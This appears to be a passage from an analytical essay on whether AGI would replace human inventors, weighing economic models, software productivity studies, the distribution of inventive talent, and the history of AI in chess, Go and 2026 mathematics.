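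The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did, even if it progresses rapidly in the laboratory. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after first adopting electricity, because owners had to reorganise the work around it. Kapoor was not surprised by the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks in November, and thought that researchers still had much to learn about such work. On this view, companies could still be employing human inventors in 2044 even if AGI arrived long before then.

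## From matching inventors to replacing them

A machine that can do an inventor's work does not necessarily take the inventor's job. Economists call two things substitutes if a company buys less of one when the other becomes cheaper, and complements if it buys more. A laboratory may hire fewer technicians when robots that fill test tubes become cheaper, but more biologists when microscopes do.

Abbott's prediction that AGI will replace the average researcher combines three claims:

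- AI can do the work of the average inventor.
- Companies would choose AI over the inventor, given what each costs.
- Fewer people would then invent.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose AI halves the human work in each invention, and a company responds to the lower cost by pursuing three times as many inventions. The company would then need 50 per cent more people.

### Abbott's copying argument

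Abbott expects companies to switch to machines once they outperform the average researcher, because researchers are scarce and costly to train, while copying software costs nothing. He also thinks one machine could do the work of a large team. In medicine, he argues, it might even be unethical to keep people on a task after a machine has been shown to get better results for patients.

The shortage of researchers is a better reason to want machines than to dismiss people, because a company that has never been able to hire enough chemists may keep the ones it has and add machines.

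Running the copies still costs money, and people may have to check the results, as Anthropic's staff did for its cryptographic attacks. In a field that depends on experiments, the copies also need enough equipment, since a thousand copies of a metallurgist cannot all use the same furnace.

Outperforming the average researcher is also too low a standard, because the company could give that researcher the machine. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at the University of Oxford, argues in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* that AGI would have to outperform people using AGI. He expects people and machines to have different blind spots. In 2023, years after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably defeat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions. This proves that a very strong program can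 have a serious weakness, but not that a person and a program together design better products than the program alone, or that the improvement would be worth a salary.

Patent law gives companies another reason to keep human inventors. Abbott warned the USPTO in 2019 that if inventions made by AI could not be patented, a company might have to rely on human researchers even when AI was more efficient. The rule that an inventor must be a person has this effect, but a company could meet it with far fewer researchers than it employs now.

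### If the supply of AI is unlimited

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, work out what would happen if companies could have as many copies as they wanted. They picture questions spread along a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers reason from the known answer, so their work loses value steadily as questions get further away from it, and beyond a distance *q* they have nothing useful to offer. Geniuses create new knowledge. They can answer any question, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. At distance *d*, the values are

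routine worker: 1 − *d*/*q*

AI genius: 1 − η*d*²

where η measures how costly it is for AI to create new knowledge. If *q* is 0.4 and η is 3, a question at distance 0.1 is worth 0.75 when a routine worker answers it and 0.97 when AI does. At distance 0.3, the worker's answer is worth only 0.25 and AI's is worth 0.73.

At first, contracts and established practices keep routine workers in their jobs. Once managers are free to reassign the work, AI takes all of it if η is no more than 1/*q*². Routine workers keep some of it only if, on the hardest questions they can handle, an answer from AI would cost more than it is worth. Human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge because, by assumption, AI in the model is never more efficient than they are.

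These routine workers resemble patent law's skilled person, who applies what is already known. The average industrial researcher sometimes goes further, so we can't tell from the model exactly what would happen to that person. The model also leaves out wages and the price of renting computers. With unlimited AI, a company never has a reason to leave a question to someone who would answer it slightly less well. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that treating AI as an independent worker leaves out its use as a tool, which they think may prove more valuable.

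### If computing is scarce

When computing is limited, a company may keep people who are worse than a machine at everything. Suppose that in an hour the machine can produce 20 designs or run 10 tests, while a researcher can produce one design or run two tests. A test takes the machine as long as two designs, but it takes the researcher only as long as half a design. The researcher therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in testing.

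If every design needs one test, the machine working alone should spend 20 minutes of each hour designing and 40 minutes testing, which gives 6⅔ tested designs. If a researcher does two of the tests, the machine can spend 24 minutes designing, and together they finish eight tested designs, 20 per cent more, even though the researcher is worse at both tasks.

That also limits what the researcher can earn. A machine could run the same two tests in 12 minutes, so an hour of the researcher's time is worth at most 0.2 machine-hours. A company that pays researchers $100 an hour would keep them on only while a machine-hour cost at least $500. If a machine-hour fell to $50, the researcher's hour would be worth at most $10. Even researchers who kept their jobs would only test the machine's designs, which doesn't usually make someone an inventor in patent law. Comparative advantage could therefore preserve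 research jobs while human inventors disappeared.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies the same limit to the whole economy. He defines AGI as knowing how to do any work with enough computing, and shows that wages then cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. Advancing science is one of his examples of a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

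As computing power grows, machines begin to do every kind of bottleneck work. Comparative advantage does not reserve any of it for people, because the number of people does not grow with the number of machines. In the example, ten researchers can test designs as fast as one machine produces them, but when the company buys another machine, it has to use machines for testing too. People may still work alongside them, but technical progress depends on the growth of computing power instead of the number of scientists. Restrepo writes that if half of humanity stopped working, "we would not be missed".

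His model gives a better outlook for pay. Total wages are at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always go on producing without it. But he assumes that scientists cannot change occupation, whereas a real researcher whose work was worth $10 an hour would probably leave. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that workers would gain. In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, they point out that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. For an inventor, the most expert part would probably be conceiving the invention.

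It is uncertain how long computing will stay scarce. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and puts the human brain's capacity at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to replace one person, all those computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Capacity has grown since 2023, and nobody knows how much computing AGI would need, so the true number could be very different.

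Thompson and colleagues think the shortage could last. Ordinary processors became 52 per cent faster each year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4 per cent faster each year between 2015 and 2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms could compensate, as they have in the past. Thompson and colleagues also cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That result may not apply to general AI, since a company can use one general system for many jobs instead of paying for a separate one for each.

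Even a great deal of computing power can be scarce if there are enough worthwhile problems to use it on. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on the model by Agrawal and colleagues, Garicano (2025) argues that people who know less than AI become redundant only if three conditions hold at once. AI must be able to work without human involvement, there must be more computing power than problems to use it on, and preparing a new problem for AI must cost at least as much as its solution is worth. Preparation includes specifying the task, supplying the data and checking the answer.

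For example, suppose AI solves 80 per cent of the problems it receives and each solution is worth $1. If preparing a problem costs 30 cents, companies prepare more until they have used up the spare computing, which then rents for 50 cents a problem. People whose work saves computing can still earn a wage. If preparation costs 90 cents, companies stop looking for new problems, the rent falls to zero, and people less capable than AI lose their jobs. An AGI that could set its own goals, as Abbott imagines, might make preparation very cheap, which in Garicano's model would help to keep people employed by keeping the computers in use.

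### If AI speeds up only part of the work

Projects have several steps, and AI may speed up some much more than others. If design takes a share *s* of a project's time, and AI makes it *k* times as fast without changing the rest, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

If design takes 30 per cent of a project's time, making it instant speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Making design 20 times as fast has almost the same effect, because the other 70 per cent of the work still takes as long as before. If people do that remaining work, the company needs 30 per cent fewer hours of human work for each project, and would have to run about 1.4 times as many projects to keep everyone employed.

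The other steps may get shorter too, however, because better designs could mean fewer failed prototypes. If this halved the time spent on building and testing, the project would run 2.9 times as fast.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the slow steps "weak links". In a talk, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calculated that infinite software would make people only about 2 per cent richer, because software is about 2 per cent of GDP. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of growth on the same idea. In a simple version, output *Y* depends on the amounts of *n* tasks:

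*Y* = [*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + *Y*ₙ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. Even if every task but one were done in infinite quantity, total output would equal only the quantity of the remaining task.

Their full model treats research the same way as production. Automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, but tasks still done by people slow this acceleration. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, yearly growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

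Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take these constraints. Forecasts also depend on when automation comes. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13 per cent by 2040, while Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 per cent, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

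Workers benefit from being the weak link, since scarce work is well paid. Radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones thinks this is because they do more than read scans, so automating most of their tasks can make the rest more valuable. Garicano emphasises that real cases vary and that someone has to accept liability. Jones expects wages to fall when AI can do every task in a job, as he thinks will happen to Uber drivers.

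In the paper that accompanies the talk, Jones observes that computers invert matrices quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Inventors make such decisions, but deciding is an intellectual task, so AGI in Abbott's sense could do it too. Weak links therefore make inventors hard to replace with AI that is good at only some parts of research. With AGI, the remaining weak links would be physical experiments, legal responsibility, and any knowledge the machine could not obtain.

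### Evidence from software companies

The best measurements of AI's effect on technical work come from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Output increased with AI, but the increase shrank at every stage between writing code and finishing a product.

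| Stage | Increase with the full set of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. This means that if AI's output became 10 per cent cheaper relative to human work, developers would raise the ratio of AI output to human work by only about 2.5 per cent. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but the total ratings or downloads that new apps received in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

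The study covers mainly public code, and the elasticity is for the tools available up to early 2026. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that it would rise if AI could review its own work reliably or take over the later stages, and they warn that the numbers may not apply outside software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The company came close to doubling only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI, then kept growing with practice. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its code changes as written by AI.

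Code review became the weakest part of the process. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and more reviewers approved code without comment. The share of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat, so the faster pace did no obvious damage. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it let staff use commercial AI tools without limits. The number of code changes is also an imperfect measure of productivity, especially when it is the target.

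At this company, AI wrote nearly all the code, while developers still directed and checked it. Other employers have also pressured engineers to use AI. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt it, according to He and colleagues. The immediate threat to those engineers' jobs came from colleagues who used AI.

Evidence from industrial laboratories is much weaker. A widely cited 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that AI had helped scientists at a large materials company discover 44 per cent more materials and file 39 per cent more patent applications. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a doctoral student, disowned the paper, saying it had no confidence in the data or findings. The figures are therefore not usable evidence for either side.

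### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Frey's other objection is that much of the knowledge that makes technology work is tacit, meaning local and unspoken. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint contained what they needed. The knowledge was in the order of the work, the tools and the way workers dealt with daily problems. Toyota's production system was hard to copy for the same reason. Frey argues that if such knowledge travelled easily, industries would not cluster in places like Silicon Valley.

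AI's solutions may be "persuasive on paper but fail in production", according to Agrawal and Gans, two of the economists who developed the model of unlimited AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). They blame poor data, governance and human factors.

By contrast, Garicano writes that AI, unlike earlier information technology, can acquire tacit knowledge. He states this as a premise and does not defend it at length, but AI could do so in several ways.

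A robotic laboratory can record every temperature, quantity and failed attempt, including details that a technician would never write down. But it records only what its instruments measure, and its software still has to interpret the results. The A-Lab in California misinterpreted some of its results in 2023.

Companies could also record people at work. Frey replies that employees may not share what they know when they are being watched, and that recording everything would conflict with European privacy law. These objections are strongest against recording whole economies. A company that wants to capture one laboratory's methods needs much less data and may be able to get its staff to agree.

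Simulation can sometimes make tacit knowledge unnecessary. The program that designed NASA's antenna did not need an engineer's feel for antennas, because it could calculate how each shape would perform. Simulations of wear or corrosion are harder to trust without physical tests.

Frey's examples are mostly about production, and he is arguing against Good's claim that the machine would be the last invention people need to make. Abbott's claim is narrower. A machine could conceive a new car and leave people to work out how to manufacture it. Tacit knowledge would then protect production engineers more than inventors, though it would also protect inventors in fields where a good design depends on knowing how a particular factory or material behaves.

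### Jobs and the number of inventors

Employment data show some displacement, though not specifically of inventors. Garicano cites payroll records showing that early-career employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI. He also cites a study of customer support in which AI helped the least experienced workers most. These findings are compatible, because a tool can make each beginner more productive while reducing the number of beginners a company needs. If the same happens in research, companies may keep their senior inventors and train fewer new ones.

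AI could also increase the number of people who invent. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect that AI may make many people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable, but may also open design, software development and other skilled work to people who could not do it before. Someone with a good idea for a tool but no engineering degree might be able to develop it with AI. Abbott's forecast that people will invent less does not account for these newcomers.

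Patent records will not easily show which effect is larger. Applicants have to name people as inventors no matter how much of the work AI did, so the number of named inventors could hold steady or even rise while AI took over most of the inventing.

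## Whether exceptional inventors would still outdo the machine

Abbott expects the creative genius of one group of human inventors to keep AGI from replacing them. How large this group is, and how long it lasts, depends on how widely inventors differ in ability and how fast machines advance through that range.

Inventors have exceptional ability if, given the same time, money and problems as their colleagues, they would keep producing much better inventions. One famous invention does not prove such ability. Suppose a million inventors are equally able, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough every year. After 20 years, about 1,000 of them will have had three or more breakthroughs by luck alone. A rich laboratory can also make an ordinary inventor look exceptional, and so can persistence, such as testing a 600th compound after 599 have failed.

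Patent law no longer tries to separate these causes. Abbott told the USPTO that the old "flash of creative genius" test had forced judges to make subjective decisions about an inventor's state of mind. The difference still matters for his forecast, however, because people could keep a lasting lead only through ability. A company can buy a machine more attempts and equipment, and software does not get discouraged.

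### How unequal inventors are

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of people with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two and one with ten. Francis Narin and Anthony Breitzman found a similar pattern in 1995 among inventors at four semiconductor companies. In 2021 Mathias Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen calculated that the most cited 1 per cent of scientists received 21 per cent of citations in 2015, up from 14 per cent in 2000.

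Large differences in output do not require large differences in talent. William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, suggested in 1957 that a researcher's output is the product of about eight factors, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and persisting with revisions. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight would produce

1.5⁸ ≈ 26

times as much. On this account a very productive inventor may be only moderately better at each part of the work. The same multiplication would penalise a machine with one serious weakness, however good it was at everything else.

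Economists have used early deaths to estimate how replaceable leading scientists are, since a sudden death removes the person without changing much else. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. After a star died, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. In a later study of 452 deaths, Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that people who had never worked with the star published more in the star's field after the death, and that these papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

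So colleagues could not easily replace these scientists, but their fields could advance without them, sometimes in better directions. Neither study isolates the effect of talent, because a star scientist also brings grants, contacts and influence over what gets published. Ordinary inventors are also hard for their collaborators to replace. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell found in 2018 that eight years after an inventor's early death, the surviving co-inventors' patents, weighted by citations, were 15 per cent lower.

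### How many people would stay ahead

Assume that inventive ability follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes people's heights. If a machine stands *z* standard deviations above the human average, the number of inventors above it, out of a million, is

*N*(*z*) = 1,000,000 × [1 − Φ(*z*)],

where Φ(*z*) is the share of the distribution below *z*.

| Machine's level | Inventors above it |
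|---|---|
| Average | 500,000 |
| 1 standard deviation above | about 159,000 |
| 2 above | about 22,800 |
| 3 above | about 1,350 |
| 4 above | about 32 |
| 5 above | probably none |

Abbott's two descriptions of AGI fall at opposite ends of this table. Half of all inventors would outdo a machine "comparable to a person", far too many to call geniuses, and none would outdo a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. His prediction that a small number of exceptional people will go on inventing is true only in the lower rows. A machine that started at the average and improved by half a standard deviation a year would reach the row with 32 people in eight years.

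Nobody has measured inventive ability on such a scale. The true distribution may have a longer upper tail, in which case more people would be ahead of a very good machine. The skew in how many patents and papers people produce doesn't settle this, because modest differences in skill can multiply, as Shockley described, into large differences in output.

### A machine with many attempts

The table compares one typical attempt by the machine with one by each person. But a company can run the machine many times and keep the best result. If the quality of its attempts is normally distributed, the expected quality of the best of *m* independent attempts rises as follows.

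| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the machine's own mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Suppose the machine is exactly average and its attempts vary as much as inventors do. Its best attempt out of 1,000 would then be better than the typical attempt of all but about 600 of the million inventors. If its attempts vary only half as much, which is plausible because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, its expected best falls to 1.6 standard deviations above average, and about 53,000 inventors remain ahead.

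People can also try more than once. If an inventor three standard deviations above average makes ten attempts, the best one is expected to be 4.5 standard deviations above average. The average machine would need about 200,000 attempts to equal that. That many attempts are feasible for software or a short proof, but not for a hip implant.

All of this requires someone, or some program, to recognise the best attempt. If the score used to choose among the attempts has a correlation of ρ with their true quality, the expected quality of the chosen one is

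ρ × (expected best).

The machine gets the full 3.2 if checking is perfect (ρ = 1), 1.6 if ρ is 0.5, and less than 1 if ρ is 0.3. In the last case, more than 160,000 inventors are still ahead of it. If a company can only find out which pesticide designs work by spraying a field, a thousand designs are worth little more than one.

### Chess and Go

Exceptional people keep their lead only while AI is between the average and the best. Games offer the longest record of AI crossing that range. In 1967, a chess program called Mac Hack played in tournaments at about the level of an ordinary club competitor. Belle earned the title of master in the United States in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs took 30 years to get from the average competitor to the world champion, and 14 of those years came after Belle became a master.

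Go programs advanced through the professional levels much faster than through the amateur ones. In 2012 and 2013, the best programs needed a head start of four stones to beat strong professionals. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, with no head start in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol five months later and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. The average industrial inventor is more like a professional player than an amateur, so the 19 months between the wins over Fan Hui and Ke Jie are probably a better comparison for Abbott's forecast than the decades Go programs spent at amateur level.

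Strong players working with a computer stayed ahead of computers for longer than unaided players did. Kasparov helped to start "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a program, and played the first such match in 1998. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines. Their opponents included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs' skill was knowing which program to trust in which kind of position. The lead of such teams shrank as programs improved, and by the mid-2010s a human partner seldom added anything. The lead ended perhaps 15 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, though no one recorded an exact date.

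Go had no comparable period. By the time Google DeepMind paired professionals with AlphaGo for an exhibition in 2017, the program had won 60 online games in a row against leading players. Later that year AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying human games, beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100 games to none. Professionals have since learned from the programs, and Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that the quality of their moves had improved noticeably after AlphaGo, but they still lose to the machine.

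### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is closer to invention than any game is, because its problems have no fixed list of legal moves and a good solution may need a new concept. AI crossed much of the range of human mathematical ability within a year. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites an interview published in December 2025 in which Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist, described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription.

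The First Proof project collects research problems whose contributors have solved them but never posted the solutions online. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that four AI systems, using models available by 28 May, attempted ten of these problems in a controlled test graded by expert referees. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that was flawless or needed only minor revision, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Tao considers most other evidence of AI's mathematical ability distorted, because companies announce their successes but not their failures.

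On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. The announcement started a dispute over how much credit human mathematicians deserved. Tristan Buckmaster, one of those involved, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the approach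 and steered the work towards a situation resembling a simpler case he already understood. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a statement quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026).

That makes the Riemann proof the work of a human and machine team, like the ones that once led in chess. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, to which humans contributed less. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space in a consistent way. It asks whether every such operator of limited strength, on a certain space with infinitely many dimensions, must map some smaller closed part of the space into itself. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such part into itself. Anthropic's researchers read, confirmed and helped to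 present the argument, and the Lean version passed three separate proof checkers, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Two problems are too few to establish a trend, and they may not be equally hard, but they don't suggest that teams will keep their lead in mathematics for 15 years.

Alessandro Masullo had spent 12 years on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made Masullo's draft public on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a year before they had planned to finish editing and reviewing it, as EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports. The draft was 940 pages long. Within hours, readers using AI had reported problems in it, according to Torres. Even if Masullo can repair the draft, he will not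 have been first, despite 12 years of unusual persistence.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compares the proof with Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a person playing that move at one in 10,000, and commentators at first took it for a mistake. Go players could soon see why the move was good, but nobody yet understands the Riemann proof well enough to explain it. According to Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was 60,000.

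### What mathematicians expect to keep

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote after the Navier–Stokes announcement that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes his view that people are "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, thinks even top researchers will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up. He has seen AI systems produce "beautiful new ideas" that go well beyond fast calculation.

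Others point to how much remains unsolved. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, accepts that AI can make groundbreaking contributions. But in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) judges that OpenAI's October papers made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that connect number theory with other branches of mathematics. He adds that some of the papers were wrong. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, says that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved despite massive spending on computing. These limits would help exceptional people only if those people could solve what AI cannot, and the best mathematicians have failed to solve the same problems for decades.

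Many mathematicians expect to keep a different kind of work. In his August essay, Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and building it into the field's standard theory. He thinks the last stage is the slowest, the most valuable and the least suited to AI. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that the profession should value understanding, judgement, vision and communication over being first to a result, since AI can now produce a decent result within an hour.

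In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that mathematicians should stop trying to stay ahead of AI at all, even at proposing good questions. He says machines can help to explore and evaluate, but they "cannot decide what matters to *us*", and making that decision has become a central part of a mathematician's job. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede similarly argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight they can share, so one that nobody understands has not served its purpose.

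Inventors can take less comfort from these arguments than mathematicians can. If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, it needs people who understand it. But a company can sell a pesticide that kills beetles and spares bees before anyone fully understands how it works. People would still decide which products are worth having, but customers and managers already do much of that without a talent for invention. Tao's last stage applies better to invention. He notes that many applications of mathematics become feasible only after people have digested the theory behind them. An engineer who could turn a 60,000-page proof into a usable method would be doing inventive work, at least until a machine could do it.

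### Fields without quick and certain checking

According to Tao, AI has succeeded in mathematics because proofs can be checked objectively, need no contact with the physical world, and have a huge digital literature available for training. He says it performs poorly on tasks that are subjective, involve the real world or have little data. Chess and Go suit AI even better than mathematics, because a program can play millions of games against itself in a few days.

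Most inventors work under worse conditions. In the arithmetic above, slow tests keep *m* small and unreliable early measurements keep ρ small. Exceptional inventors are also most valuable under these conditions, because picking the three designs worth testing saves years. A study that Scientific American described in 2025 suggests why machines might do this poorly. An AI model learned to predict a planet's orbit around a star without learning the physical laws behind it, so it could have failed in a situation unlike those in its training data. Results from 2025 are weak evidence about current models, but an inventor working with an unfamiliar material faces the same difficulty.

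One good reply is that human experts have to wait for the same tests, so the machine needs only to choose as well as they do, and it can draw on far more published results. Another is that quick checking explains less of the recent mathematics than it seems to. Lean can confirm a finished proof, but it can't show whether a half-finished approach is promising. Alpöge and Claude worked for months with unfinished ideas, and many of those had to be worth pursuing for the proof to succeed. If AI has learned to judge incomplete arguments, some of that judgement may carry over to incomplete designs.

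The second reply is more convincing about conceiving ideas than about choosing among them. Mathematicians can test an unfinished idea on small examples in minutes, but metallurgists usually can't. The precedents therefore support a short interval in software, circuit design and other fields with accurate simulators. They support a longer one in materials, mechanical design and medicine, where exceptional people may go on choosing what to test after AI has become better at proposing ideas. The 30 years that chess took is probably too long an estimate, since the same general models are used in all these fields and improve across them.

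The organisers of the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed in 2016, want an AI system to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2050 without human intervention, from forming the hypothesis to analysing the data. Ross King, one of the organisers, told Scientific American in 2025 that he was almost certain AI would become good enough, and that the question was whether it would take ten years or 50. Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse expected such a discovery by 2030 at the latest, most likely in materials or in diseases such as Alzheimer's, two areas where research depends on slow experiments.

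The supply of exceptional inventors could also shrink before machines overtake them. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, warned in the same article that AI is taking over tasks that junior scientists learn from, so some may never acquire the skills that lead to a Nobel Prize. At present, most of Abbott's geniuses spend their early careers doing an average researcher's work.

### From human level to superintelligence

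Abbott's fourth phase ends when AGI becomes superintelligent, and exceptional inventors would lose their advantage by then at the latest. Müller and Bostrom, whose survey Abbott used for his date, also asked respondents how likely it was that, once a machine matched typical people in most professions, some machine would greatly surpass every human in most of them within two years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for 30 years, and the averages were 19 and 62 per cent.

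| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Interval for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference participants | 15% | 90% | About 15 years |
| Participants in the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% | About 24 years |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 5% | 55% | About 27 years |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All respondents | 10% | 75% | About 19 years |

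The last column is approximate because it assumes a straight line between the two medians. Adding the figure for all respondents to Abbott's date of 2044 puts superintelligence at about 2063, and an inventor who was 40 when AGI arrived would be close to retirement by then.

The overall figure leans towards the answers of participants at the AGI conferences, who expected the shortest interval. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) counts only the most cited authors among the respondents as leading experts, and this group gave no better than even odds for 30 years. It also describes a survey that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni sent to 193 fellows of a leading AI association in 2016. Of those who replied, about two-thirds thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and a quarter chose "never".

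Even a correct estimate of this interval would probably overstate how long exceptional inventors will still outdo the machine, because a machine overtakes the best inventor before it *greatly* surpasses everyone. In mathematics, AI has been solving problems that defeated the best people while still failing at ordinary office work. In fields like that, much of the interval has passed before AGI exists. However, a machine could greatly surpass people in most professions and still be behind the best mechanical designers.

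Recent forecasters expect a much shorter period in which only exceptional people can outdo the machine. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, it might last months instead of decades.

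## Whether an unusual insight would still come from people

The other human inventor who remains in Abbott's forecast is a person of ordinary intelligence with a groundbreaking insight. This person must think of something that standard machines "cannot easily recreate", but doesn't have to be cleverer than the machines. Such an insight might come from noticing a problem nobody has stated, from private experience, from an accident, or from doubting what everyone else in the field assumes. Some of these depend more on the person's circumstances than on an unusual mind.

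### How often a machine has the same idea

Whether a machine can easily recreate an insight depends on how many times someone runs it. If the machine has the idea with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it has the idea at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An idea that turns up on average once in 1,000 runs of an AI system has a 63 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 runs and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. At a dollar a run, 3,000 runs would cost less than a week's pay for a researcher on $200,000 a year. An insight has to be far rarer for repeated runs to be likely to miss it. If it turns up once in a million runs, a company would need about 700,000 runs for even odds of finding it.

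Real runs are not independent, because copies of one model share the same training and the same blind spots. Suppose the model can produce only one insight in ten, with a one in 100 chance on each run, and can never produce the other nine. The average chance per run is still one in 1,000, but 1,000 runs would find only about 10 per cent of the insights, and a million runs would find no more. Repetition is a problem in practice. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a Stanford study, found that when a language model generated 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics, only about 200 per topic were distinct.

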